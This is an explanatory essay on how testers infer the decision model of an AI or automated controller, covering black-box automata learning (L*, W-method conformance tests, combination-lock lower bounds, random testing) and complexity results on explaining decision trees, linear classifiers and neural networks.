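# Discovering how an AI system under test makes its decisions, and why this is harder than designing one

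## What a decision model is and why testers look for one

Before anyone relies on a system, engineers verify and validate it. They verify that it meets its specification, the written account of what it should do, and validate that it does what its users need. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, applies both definitions unchanged to artificial intelligence. The AI part is one more subsystem to check, along with its connections to the rest of the system.

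Checking the behaviour of the system under test gets harder, partly because often nobody can tell the tester how it makes its decisions. A training algorithm may have set its internal numbers, or successive engineers may have written rules that interact in ways none of them foresaw. The tester then has to work out a decision model, which is a description of how the system turns inputs and remembered history into decisions. Whether this is harder than designing the system depends on what sort of description the tester wants and how much of the system the tester can examine.

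A tester with black-box access can only choose inputs and see outputs. Each such exchange is called a query, and usually consists of one input or one sequence of inputs, together with the response. White-box access also lets the tester read and change the system's rules, its internal activity, or its weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns during training.

### Four meanings of "decision model" in one small controller

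Ten times a second, an imaginary driver-assistance controller receives the gap to the car ahead, measured in seconds of driving time, and issues a command to either brake or hold speed. It brakes when the gap is below 1 second and holds speed when the gap is above 2 seconds. In between, it repeats its previous command, so that the brakes don't switch on and off repeatedly when the gap hovers around a single threshold. It starts out holding speed.

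Its decision model might mean the input-output function, which assigns a command to every possible history of readings. The command depends on earlier readings as well as the latest one. It is hold after readings of 3.0 and then 1.5, but brake after 0.8 and then 1.5.

It might also mean a state machine, a model with a finite number of internal states in which each input causes a move to a next state and an output. Two states are enough:

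| Current state | Gap below 1 s | Gap from 1 to 2 s | Gap above 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | brake; go to Braking | hold; stay | hold; stay |
| Braking | brake; stay | brake; stay | hold; go to Cruising |

A decision model might also mean the set of rules that an engineer wrote. Three short rules produce this table, but so would thirty clumsy ones with nested exceptions, and a tester who has to maintain the rules will care which set the car uses.

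Finally, suppose the manufacturer wrote no rules and instead trained a neural network on recorded drives. The decision model can then mean the mechanism inside the network, including any circuit, which is a part that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Imagine two such networks. One stores only whether the car is braking or cruising. The other stores the smallest gap since the road was last clear, and brakes whenever that gap is below 1 second. They give the same command on every possible history, so testers cannot tell them apart by querying them. Then an engineer raises the braking threshold to 1.2 seconds while the car is moving, when the gap is 1.5 seconds but was 1.1 a few moments earlier. The first network keeps holding speed, but the second brakes at once because its stored gap of 1.1 seconds is now below the threshold, even though the current gap is not.

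Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, deliberately made a related mistake about a real machine whose design they knew. They connected a Lego robot with two ultrasonic sensors to a living culture of cortical neurons. Signals from the sensors made the neurons fire, and an algorithm used the order in which eight of them first fired to decide which side the nearest obstacle was on. The robot steered accordingly and avoided obstacles for 1,500 seconds. The researchers then played an analyst who believed the information lay in how many spikes the whole culture produced from moment to moment, regardless of which neurons produced them. They trained a statistical classifier on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, where it identified the correct side about nine times in ten. They suspect most physiologists would stop investigating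 at that point, but the theory was wrong because the steering algorithm never used the total counts.

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate a system, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same decision. Faithfulness is how closely a description matches the process that produces the decisions. The analyst's theory scored well on something close to fidelity but failed on faithfulness. This example involves only one robot, though, and a fictional analyst who gave up early. The cases the theory got wrong were counterexamples, inputs on which the tester's current model and the real system disagree, and a more persistent analyst would have started from them.

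### What the designer has and the tester lacks

The designer of the gap controller knows that the middle band is there to stop the brakes flickering. The designer also knows how the controller divides into parts and has names for what passes between them, such as the variable "braking" in the code. The tester has only a log of gaps and commands. At 1.5 seconds the car sometimes brakes and sometimes does not, and a hidden timer, a dependence on road speed or a faulty sensor may explain the log about as well as a stored state does.

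The designer's other advantage, probably the largest, is that any controller that works is acceptable, so the designer can pick a simple one, whereas the tester has to find the controller the system actually uses.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave this asymmetry its best-known form in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about small imaginary machines. His Vehicle 2 has two sensors, each of which sets the speed of one of two motors. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the vehicle tends to turn away from whatever stimulates it; if the wires cross, it charges. *Emergent complexity* (Chialvo, 2008) quotes the key passage and gives its moral as the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention"; *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) has "synthesis" instead of "invention". Braitenberg argued that building a machine and watching what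 it does is deduction, which follows a straight path, whereas guessing its structure from outside is induction, in which "one has to search for the way". He added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

Dawson and colleagues give a good example of the overestimate. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song, and she picks one song out of several. Researchers had typically assumed that she used one mechanism to locate the sound and another to analyse it. Barbara Webb and her co-workers built a robot with four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for turning, and designed it only to locate sound. It still chose between songs, and it did worse when they changed the interval between syllables. Experimenters had taken both behaviours as signs of a separate song analyser.

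Braitenberg was writing about observing a machine from outside. White-box access removes only some of the difficulty. The Brown University course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* (2001) distinguish two problems. The first is that many machines can produce the same behaviour, so the mechanism can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The second is that even an engineer who has the program or the wiring diagram may struggle to explain how it produces the behaviour.

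The law also makes design look easier than it is for an engineer with a specification. Invention is downhill when any interesting result counts as success, as it does for Braitenberg's inventor, who builds something and accepts whatever it does. A carmaker cannot work that way. Dawson and colleagues describe a student who had a specific behavior in mind. She built two copies of Vehicle 2 from Lego and put a light on the back of one so that the other would follow it in convoy. It never did, even after she made stronger lamps with their own battery packs. The robots did plenty of other interesting things, which onlookers noticed before she did.

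So the bare claim that discovery is harder than design needs unpacking. It runs together at least three comparisons.

The cleanest comparison between designing a decision model and discovering one is between writing a set of rules and recovering it. Both tasks involve the same rules, somebody once knew what those rules were, and a researcher could in principle time both tasks.

When engineers train a network, they choose the data, the architecture and the target, and an algorithm finds the weights. Nobody plans how the resulting mechanism will work, divides it into parts or names those parts. Training a network looks easier than understanding it largely because the engineers skipped this work, which the analyst now has to do.

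Another comparison is between building a readable system and explaining an unreadable one. A buyer or regulator choosing between the two systems needs to know whether the one that is readable by design performs well enough to replace the other. Evidence on one of these comparisons carries over poorly to the others. For example, a proof that hidden rules take many queries to recover does not show whether a readable alternative to a particular neural network exists.

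### Why testing needs the model

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) make the most direct case for looking inside a system in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. They wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. An autonomous system combines current inputs, memory, mission context and possible actions in more ways than any test programme can cover. For example, ten input quantities with a hundred possible values each make 10^20 combinations at a single instant, and a rig running a million tests a second would need about three million years to try them all. They argue that sampling does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in service and because a small change in input can cause a large change in response. They conclude that mission-level results and black-box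 testing cannot establish that the decisions are dependable, so testers need to see inside the system. Another paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses similarly concludes that assurance has to cover situations that differ significantly from any that testers tried before fielding.

Sparrow and colleagues want enough visibility into a system to judge it without full code coverage, which they think is impossible for advanced systems. This differs from the usual aim of white-box testing in software engineering, which is to cover more of the code.

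Much of Sparrow and colleagues' case concerns diagnosis. They divide a decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, though they admit that the boundaries are not always clear. Early in 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian, and press reports at the time suggested that the car had detected the person and taken no evasive action. While the investigation was still open, Sparrow and colleagues listed some possible explanations as illustrations. The car might have failed at perception, by classifying the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or by misjudging where the pedestrian was relative to the road. It might have reasoned badly, by predicting that the pedestrian would be clear in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the response to the safety driver, because such identifications were so often false alarms. These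 failures would look the same to a bystander, but each would need a different repair.

A tester also needs to know when a fault can't be fixed. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion. If it misses fast-moving targets, something is broken and an engineer can fix it. If it struggles with slow ones, raising the detection threshold will reduce false alarms but also lose real targets, so somebody has to choose a trade-off. A stationary target may be indistinguishable from its background, whatever the design. Engineers can tell from the physics of radar which case applies. For many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy and which are hard, so the tester has to find out from the system itself.

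Pullum adds a difficulty that would remain even with unlimited time. She summarises a survey of engineers by Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019), in which one of the leading complaints about machine learning was the lack of an oracle, a reliable source of correct answers against which to compare outputs. Another was uncertainty about how a system will behave on untested inputs, since slight changes can alter its behaviour radically. A decision model lets a tester judge a rule such as "between 1 and 2 seconds, repeat the last command" once, on its merits, instead of judging thousands of separate outputs, though it does not supply the missing answers. If the model is faithful, it also gives the tester grounds for predicting the system's behaviour on inputs nobody has tested.

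Official guidance in the United States now addresses the subject. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that September. Both cover testing during development. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented the first guidebook in June, in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, and listed "model visibility" among its topics; Sparrow had led the 2018 study. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing, which examines whether a system is effective and suitable in use. The office that issued the guidebooks acknowledges on the Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled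 Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

### The case for testing behaviour alone

Many systems can be tested without discovering a decision model. Sparrow and colleagues exempt those that decide by simple thresholds or combine a few sensors, such as anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parking. Traditional testing works for these systems because few distinct situations can arise. The gap controller belongs to the same class. A tester who knows that it has two states and three kinds of input can check all six entries of its table in an afternoon. This is conformance testing, which means running a planned set of tests to check that a system behaves according to a given model. The tester still uses a model, but the designer supplied it, so nobody had to discover it.

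A broader defence of behavioural testing is that some purposes don't require knowing the design. Marom and colleagues grant that reverse engineering succeeds for practical purposes once it yields a working predictor, whether or not that predictor resembles the actual design, though basic science needs the design itself. A buyer could reason the same way, since licensing authorities pass human drivers on how they drive, without inspecting their brains.

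Sparrow and colleagues give two reasons why the analogy is weaker than it looks. Training and common sense prevent many human failures that nobody thinks to test for, but testers have to check a machine for them explicitly. Machines with the same design and training are also likely to fail in the same ways, possibly across a whole fleet at once.

Behavioural testers can partly make up for the missing oracle with metamorphic testing, which Pullum lists. The tester checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should, without knowing the right output for any single input. For the gap controller, shortening every gap in a history should never turn a brake command into a hold. A tester can check this thousands of times without looking inside the controller.

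The behavioural case depends on knowing what situations the system will meet. If a tester can sample those situations fairly, the failure rate in the sample estimates the failure rate in service without a decision model, though catching rare failures takes a great many samples. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous systems will not usually know the distribution to sample from, even when there is no adversary. They give no measurements, and the claim is presumably truer of a military vehicle in unfamiliar country than of a machine that sorts parcels in one warehouse.

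## What has been proved about learning a model from tests alone

When nobody knows how often each situation will arise, a tester can't rely on sampling and may try to recover the decision model itself from queries alone. For state machines, mathematicians have worked out how many queries this takes. The central result is in Dana Angluin's 1987 paper *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. Her algorithm, L*, recovers a state machine exactly from a modest number of queries, provided somebody tells the tester when the current model is wrong and supplies a counterexample. Testers who can't see inside the system usually don't have this help, and without it the number of queries needed can grow exponentially.

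Imagine a controller with a light that shows whether it is on, and two inputs. "Press" toggles it on and off, and "brake" switches it off. After three brakes in a row it locks out for good, and no input will turn it on again. A press before the third brake resets the count. The designer needs five states, and the light is on in only one of them:

| State | After press | After brake |
|---|---|---|
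| Off | On | One brake |
| On | Off | One brake |
| One brake | On | Two brakes |
| Two brakes | On | Locked |
| Locked | Locked | Locked |

The tester sees only the light. To make a query, the tester takes a fresh controller, gives it a sequence of inputs and notes whether the light is on at the end. Computer scientists call this a membership query because it shows whether the sequence is a member of the set of sequences that leave the light on.

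### Building the model with L*

A tester who runs L* keeps an observation table. Each row stands for an access sequence, a series of inputs that brings the controller into some state. Each column stands for further inputs to try from there, and the entry records the light at the end. Two access sequences with different rows must lead to different states, but if their rows are the same, the tester provisionally treats the two states as one.

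The table must meet two conditions before the tester can read a model off it. It must be closed, meaning that adding one input to any access sequence gives a row already in the main part of the table, so that every move leads to a known state. It must also be consistent, meaning that access sequences with identical rows still have identical rows after the same input is added to each. *Learning Automata* (Smofsky and Panangaden, 2024), a set of course notes that restates Angluin's algorithm, describes how to repair a table that fails either condition. If the table is not closed, the tester moves the unmatched sequence into the main part. If it is not consistent, the tester adds a column labelled with the input that split the two rows, followed by the label of the column in which they then differed.

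The tester starts with the empty sequence, and the light is off. One press turns it on, which matches no existing row, so "press" joins the main part of the table. A brake, two presses, or a press and then a brake all leave the light off, which matches the first row. After five queries the table is closed and consistent. The model has two states, on and off, and is roughly what anyone would write down after trying the controller for a minute.

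The tester now submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query, to ask whether the model and the system behave the same on every possible sequence. Angluin assumes a teacher who answers truthfully and gives a counterexample whenever the answer is no. The shortest counterexample here is brake, brake, brake, press. The model predicts that the light will come on, but it stays off.

In the original version of L*, the tester adds the counterexample and all its beginnings as new rows. The rows for no input and for three brakes look the same, since the light is off in both cases, but a press turns it on in only one of them. The tester therefore adds the column "press", which separates the locked state from the rest. Two brakes still look like none, until a further brake leads to lockout in one case and not in the other. That inconsistency produces the column "brake, press", and another like it produces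 "brake, brake, press". The finished table has five different rows:

| Inputs so far | Nothing more | Press | Brake, press | Brake, brake, press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | on | on | on |
| Press | on | off | on | on |
| One brake | off | on | on | off |
| Two brakes | off | on | off | off |
| Three brakes | off | off | off | off |

This time the teacher agrees that the model is right. The whole run takes 34 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

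### How the number of queries grows

Suppose the system has n states and k possible inputs, and the longest counterexample is m inputs long. Each wrong hypothesis leads to a new one with at least one more state, so the tester makes at most n equivalence queries. The table never needs more than n columns. Its main part has at most n + m(n − 1) rows, since there are at most n − 1 counterexamples and each adds at most m rows. Each of these rows also has k one-input extensions to check. That gives at most n(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) entries, or 315 for the lockout controller. The bound is polynomial, meaning it grows like a fixed power of the size of the machine.

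Later variants need fewer queries, mostly because they use each counterexample more efficiently. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire used a binary search to find the one ending that matters, instead of copying all the counterexample's beginnings into the table. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) gives the bound as n(n + nk) queries for the table plus n log m for the searches, which comes to 85 for the lockout controller. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a classification tree. Their worst-case bound is looser, but the 2017 paper reports that on verification problems their version usually needed far fewer membership queries and only a few more equivalence queries.

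*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces a different algorithm, called L#. The tester keeps a tree of everything observed so far and looks for states that are "apart", meaning that some sequence has already produced different outputs from them. The number of queries grows in proportion to kn² + n log m, which matches the best algorithms in the L* family.

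Suppose the designer changes the lockout constant from 3 to 10. The controller then has 12 states instead of 5, and the Rivest-Schapire bound rises from 85 to about 470, which a tester could still manage.

It is hard to find a teacher who can answer equivalence queries. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, conceded that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer them correctly. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, call the equivalence query an impossibility for practitioners, who can only approximate it. It is also unclear whether a weaker teacher would be enough. In some problems, a model must accept one set of sequences and reject another, but may accept or reject any other sequence, and the teacher only confirms that a hypothesis meets these requirements. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating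 Automata* (2026) describes it as an open problem whether such a teacher, together with membership queries, is enough for learning with a polynomial number of queries.

### Replacing the teacher with a conformance test

In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found what is now called the W-method. It produces a conformance test that is certain to expose any difference between model and system, provided that the system has no more than h states beyond those in the model. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives the method for machines with yes-or-no outputs. For each state of the model, the tester takes an input sequence that reaches it, follows that with every possible sequence of up to h + 1 inputs, and ends each result with every sequence from a set that tells the model's states apart.

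The length h + 1 follows from the proof, which Kruger and colleagues summarise. If the system passes the tests and has at most h extra states, each of its states lies within h inputs of some access sequence. Extending the tests by one more input covers every move out of those states, and the final sequences check where each move leads.

For the two-state hypothesis, the access sequences are no input and one press. The tester can tell the two states apart by the light alone, so the tests need no extra inputs at the end. The real controller has three extra states, so the middle part of each test can be up to four inputs long. There are 31 sequences of up to four inputs, and trying each after both access sequences makes 62 tests, or 47 without duplicates. One of them is the counterexample. A tester who had allowed for only two extra states would have run 30 tests, found no disagreement and accepted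 the wrong model.

With the lockout constant at 10, there are ten extra states, and the same recipe gives 8,190 tests before duplicates are removed. At 20, it gives about 8.4 million. The designer changed only one number each time. This is about as clear a case as the theory offers of discovery taking more work than design. However, it compares writing a rule with ruling out every alternative to it, and a designer who wanted that much assurance would also have to do more than write the rule.

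Better algorithms won't remove the exponential growth. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box, and calls the part of the test that deals with them unavoidable. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), with k inputs, a model of n states and up to h extra states, the total length of the tests can grow in proportion to k^(h+1) n³.

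If the tester can't put a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests is enough. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) give a short proof in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, the system may match the model for N inputs and differ from then on. They also doubt that testers can justify assuming a small h, since every extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. F. C. Hennie complained about the same exponential growth in 1964.

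Vaandrager and Melse respond to Hennie by assuming instead that every state of the system lies within h inputs of an access sequence, however many states there are. They prove that the W-method's tests are complete for all such systems. The 62 tests above therefore cover controllers with as many as 23 states, as long as every state is within three inputs of an access sequence. This helps with systems whose hidden states branch out near the familiar ones, but not with the lockout controller, whose hidden states form a chain in which each extra brake leads one step deeper.

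Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by making assumptions about which inputs matter. Their example is a toy coffee machine with four inputs, two of which never change its state in the tester's current hypothesis. Leaving those two out of the middle part of the tests reduces the number from 112 to 12. The lockout example shows the risk. Braking seems to do nothing when the controller is off, and a tester who left it out there would miss the counterexample. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester cannot check such assumptions on a black box. They combine several sets of tests built on different assumptions, and increasingly favour those that have already produced counterexamples.

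### Combination locks

Edward Moore, who founded this line of work in 1956 with *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, already knew why no method can learn every machine from a small number of tests. He asked what an experimenter could deduce about a machine from its inputs and outputs, and one of his examples behaves like a combination lock. Its states form a row. The right input moves the machine one state along, a wrong one sends it back, and the output doesn't change until the machine reaches the end. Lecture slides by Yannakakis credit Moore with the resulting lower bound, which for a machine with n states is the number of possible inputs raised to the power n − 1, because the tester may have to try every combination. With ten possible digits and five states, that is 10,000 combinations. Making the combination one digit longer adds one state to the design and multiplies the tester's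 work by ten.

Until the tester finds the right combination, they learn only that the combinations tried so far are wrong. Angluin makes this precise in her 1988 paper with an imaginary adversary who has not yet chosen the secret. Suppose the secret is a string of n binary digits. The adversary answers no to every membership query as long as two or more strings remain possible. Each answer rules out at most one string, so the tester needs 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case.

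The bound still holds if the tester can also ask equivalence queries, provided that each hypothesis has to name exactly one string. The adversary rejects each hypothesis and gives the named string as the counterexample, so the tester rules out only that string. L* avoids this problem because the tester may propose any state machine, including a lock that never opens. The only counterexample to that hypothesis is a sequence that opens the lock. One counterexample can therefore replace an exponential number of other queries, which is why L* appears to need so few.

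Lower bounds like these hold for the worst machine in a class, tested by someone who knows nothing about it. Real designers are more predictable, so a tester who suspects that the controller counts brakes can keep braking and find a lockout at 10 with eleven inputs. These proofs don't cover how well such guesses work on systems that nobody wrote by hand.

### Random tests and what they guarantee

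Angluin proposed random testing as a substitute for the teacher. The tester draws situations at random from those the system will meet in service, and checks whether the model predicts the system's response. Suppose the model is wrong in more than a share e of those situations. The chance that a single test misses the error is less than 1 − e, and the chance that n independent tests all miss it is less than (1 − e)^n. This bound is at most d when n is at least (1/e) ln(1/d). If that many tests find no disagreement, the tester can say with confidence 1 − d that the error rate is at most e.

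For an error rate of 0.0001 (e = 0.0001) and 95 per cent confidence (d = 0.05), the tester needs about 30,000 tests. The number of hidden states does not appear in the formula. A tester who goes through several hypotheses has to divide d between them. If the tester allows half of d for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, the first hypothesis takes about 36,900 tests, the second about 43,800, and each later one about 6,900 more than the one before.

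The probabilistic standard avoids the exponential number of queries, but its guarantee is weaker than that of a conformance test. Angluin shows this with the same secret string. Exact identification took 2^n − 1 queries, whereas the probabilistic standard needs a number of samples that grows only in proportion to n. If none of the samples reveals the secret, the learner may name any string that has not come up. This counts as success because a secret that hardly ever comes up adds almost nothing to the error rate.

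Suppose that drivers brake three times in a row and then press the button on one trip in 50,000. The two-state model is then wrong on 0.002 per cent of trips, well within the permitted 0.01 per cent. The chance that 30,000 random trips include no lockout is about 55 per cent, so the tester would more likely than not approve a model that omits the lockout, and the guarantee would still be correct. Whether that matters depends on how serious a lockout is, but the formula treats all errors as equally serious.

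The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If a new group of drivers taps the brake repeatedly on one trip in ten, the old 30,000 tests do not measure the model's error rate for them. Sparrow and colleagues' doubt about whether testers of autonomous systems can know the right distribution therefore applies to this method as much as to ordinary sampling. A conformance test lets the tester avoid assuming a distribution, but only by assuming a limit on the number of hidden states. For many learned systems, a tester will have no good grounds for either assumption.

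### Learning from logs, and inference against testing

In the random version of L*, the tester still chooses the inputs for the membership queries. This choice matters a great deal because finding the smallest state machine that fits a fixed set of recorded runs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every set of records. Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved a stronger result in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989. They constructed state machines whose behaviour encodes problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. A fast method for learning all state machines from random examples would solve those problems, even if its predictions were only slightly better than coin tosses and no matter what form its models took.

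Their result shows that, if certain unproven assumptions about cryptography hold, there is no general method for learning a controller from its log. The machines in the proof are contrived, so the result does not imply that an ordinary controller is hard to learn this way. But a tester with black-box access can combine L* with random tests to learn an approximation of any state machine in polynomial time. Being able to run the system may therefore be more useful to a tester than a very long record of someone else running it.

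Other researchers asked how inferring a model relates to testing a program. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), a review of testing methods that use learned models, traces the connection to Timothy Budd and Angluin in 1982 and to Elaine Weyuker in 1983. It credits Budd and Angluin with the principle that a set of tests is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the system. By that standard, the first five queries to the lockout controller were inadequate, since they led to a two-state model, and the full 34 were adequate. But to apply the standard, the tester has to know whether the inferred model is equivalent to the system, which is the equivalence query again. Weyuker built a small system that inferred LISP programs from their inputs and outputs. According to the review, she thought the criterion was impractical to apply directly but useful as a guide to choosing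 tests.

According to Rahman and Eisty, John Cherniavsky and Carl Smith showed in 1987 that inference (finding a model) is harder than testing (checking one already in hand) for recursively enumerable sets of functions. These are roughly the sets whose programs a computer could list one after another. The result does not measure the effort of design.

The lockout example shows the size of that difference. Suppose the designer supplies the correct model and the tester assumes that the real controller has no more states than the model. With the constant at 3, the W-method gives five access sequences, three middle parts and four endings, or 60 tests. This is only slightly fewer than the 62 needed by the tester who starts from the two-state guess. The correct model helps much more with the constant at 10, where the tester who has it needs 396 tests and the other needs up to 8,190, although both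 assume a limit of 12 states.

### What the proofs assume

*Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) lists the usual conditions. The machine is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same state always give the same result. It accepts every input in every state, the set of inputs is fixed, and the tester can reliably reset it to its starting state.

That last condition is hard to meet with the lockout controller. Each of the 34 queries needs a fresh start, and 15 of them lock the controller. If the lock is permanent, a tester who runs the queries separately will use up 15 controllers. Vaandrager and colleagues mention an algorithm by Roland Groz and co-workers that needs no resets and performs competitively with one of the L* variants, though its performance can differ hugely between models of similar size and structure. But no sequence of inputs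 ends a lockout, so an algorithm that used a single controller could not explore anything else after triggering one.

When a system's responses vary by chance, one query is not enough to show how it behaves. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, study systems with fixed logic and random delays, where the tester has to repeat each move often enough to estimate its timing. A standard inequality they cite implies that about 185 repetitions are enough to estimate a move's distribution of delays to within 0.1 at every point, with 95 per cent confidence. The lockout controller has ten moves, so its timing alone would take about 1,850 repetitions. Kocsis and colleagues have extended complete conformance tests to non-deterministic machines, but the simple bounds above depend on determinism.

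The finite set of inputs may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. The gap controller described earlier receives a continuous measurement, which a tester would have to sort into bands before using L*. Its behaviour changes at 1 and 2 seconds, and a tester who knew to put the boundaries there would already have discovered much of the decision model. Black-box checking searches each hypothesis for violations of a requirement while learning is still under way. It uses an adapter to translate between the model's abstract inputs and the concrete ones the system accepts. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, credit this abstraction with making the method scale to realistic systems. Somebody still has to choose the abstraction without help from L*. If the tester leaves out an input that matters, such as road speed,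 the same recorded sequence may produce different responses on different days, making a deterministic system look random.

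## What has been proved about reading a model from its rules or weights

With white-box access, the tester of the lockout controller could avoid most of this work. The tester could read its five-row table and step through it alongside the two-state guess, looking for a point where they disagree about the light. There are only 5 × 2 = 10 pairs of states, so the tester could check them all on paper without locking a controller. Raising the lockout constant to 10 increases the number of pairs only to 24, whereas the number of black-box tests grows exponentially.

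A tester can use a neural network's weights to compute its output for any one input, but the weights do not list the network's states or its output for every input, and a network with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion input combinations. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that basic questions about which part of a network produces a behaviour are infeasible to answer in general, even approximately. They disputed the expectation of many researchers that full access provides a shortcut because it lets them observe and alter every neuron.

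### What "hard" means in these proofs

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find, as with a sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it. All the hardness results below depend on that assumption or a similar one.

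An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if the explosive growth in solving time depends only on a number that stays small in practice. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two graph problems, restated here as puzzles about people who know one another. The first is to find k people such that every pair of acquaintances includes at least one of them. A known method takes time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph, so for k = 10 the multiplier is about a thousand, however many people there are. The second, called clique, is to find k people who all know one another. Trying every group of ten among 1,000 people would take about 2.6 × 10^23 attempts, and researchers believe that no method can confine the explosive growth to k. Clique is therefore fixed-parameter hard with respect to k.

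A tester who can't find the best answer might settle for one that is nearly as good. A problem is inapproximable if no polynomial-time method can guarantee a nearly best answer, though results differ in how close to the best the answer has to be.

### Explaining one decision

A hypothetical car decides whether to brake from three yes-or-no inputs: whether an obstacle is close, whether the road is wet and whether the car is going fast. Its decision tree first checks whether the road is wet. If the road is dry, the car brakes only if an obstacle is close. If the road is wet, the tree then checks the car's speed. The car brakes if it is going fast, and otherwise brakes only if an obstacle is close.

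Suppose all three answers are yes. The car brakes after two questions, neither of them about the obstacle. "Wet and fast" is a sufficient reason for braking, meaning a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. "Close" is also a sufficient reason, and a shorter one, but it does not appear on the path the car took through the tree. To check it, the tester crosses out the endings that require the obstacle to be far away. Three of the five endings remain, and the car brakes in all of them.

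To find a reason, the tester could start with all three inputs and drop each one in turn if the rest still suffice. Dropping "close" first leaves "wet and fast", and the tester can't drop either of those. This reason is subset-minimal but not the smallest. For decision trees, a tester can always find a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest is NP-hard.

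A small neural network can make the same eight decisions. One hidden neuron outputs 1 if the obstacle is close and 0 otherwise. A second adds 1 for a wet road and 1 for high speed, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or 0 if it is negative. The car brakes if the two outputs add up to at least 1. To confirm that "close" is sufficient, the tester can run the network on the four combinations of the other two inputs. With 40 inputs and one of them fixed, this method would take about 550 billion runs.

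This network allows a shortcut because neither neuron can output less than 0. A close obstacle therefore always brings the total to at least 1. Bounding each neuron separately is less useful when the neurons can't be active together. Suppose one neuron outputs a − b and another b − a, with negative results again replaced by 0. If a and b are each 0 or 1, either neuron can output 1, but not both at once. Adding their separate maxima gives 2, although the true maximum of their total is 1. The tester has to work out which neurons can be active together to get an exact answer, and the number of combinations can double with each neuron added.

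Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer four questions about a single decision. Two of these are decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
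| What is the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs suffice for the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that suffices? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

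A question is coNP-complete if deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is a level above NP, where even checking a proposed answer can be NP-hard. #P contains counting problems that researchers believe are even harder.

A linear classifier can also drive the imaginary car. It gives 2 points for a close obstacle and 1 each for a wet road and high speed, and brakes at 2 points. To find the smallest reason for a decision, the tester ranks the inputs by their points and takes them from the top until the rest can no longer change the decision. This method always works, and here it gives "close" after one step. Counting the combinations that stay below a threshold is hard, because it is like counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. Linear classifiers are therefore easier than diagrams for finding the smallest reason but harder for counting, and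 networks are never easier than either. Under further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

They don't claim that their ranking measures what people find understandable. A decision tree with a million leaves counts as easy, even though no engineer could understand the whole tree, because the ranking judges the computation needed relative to the tree's size.

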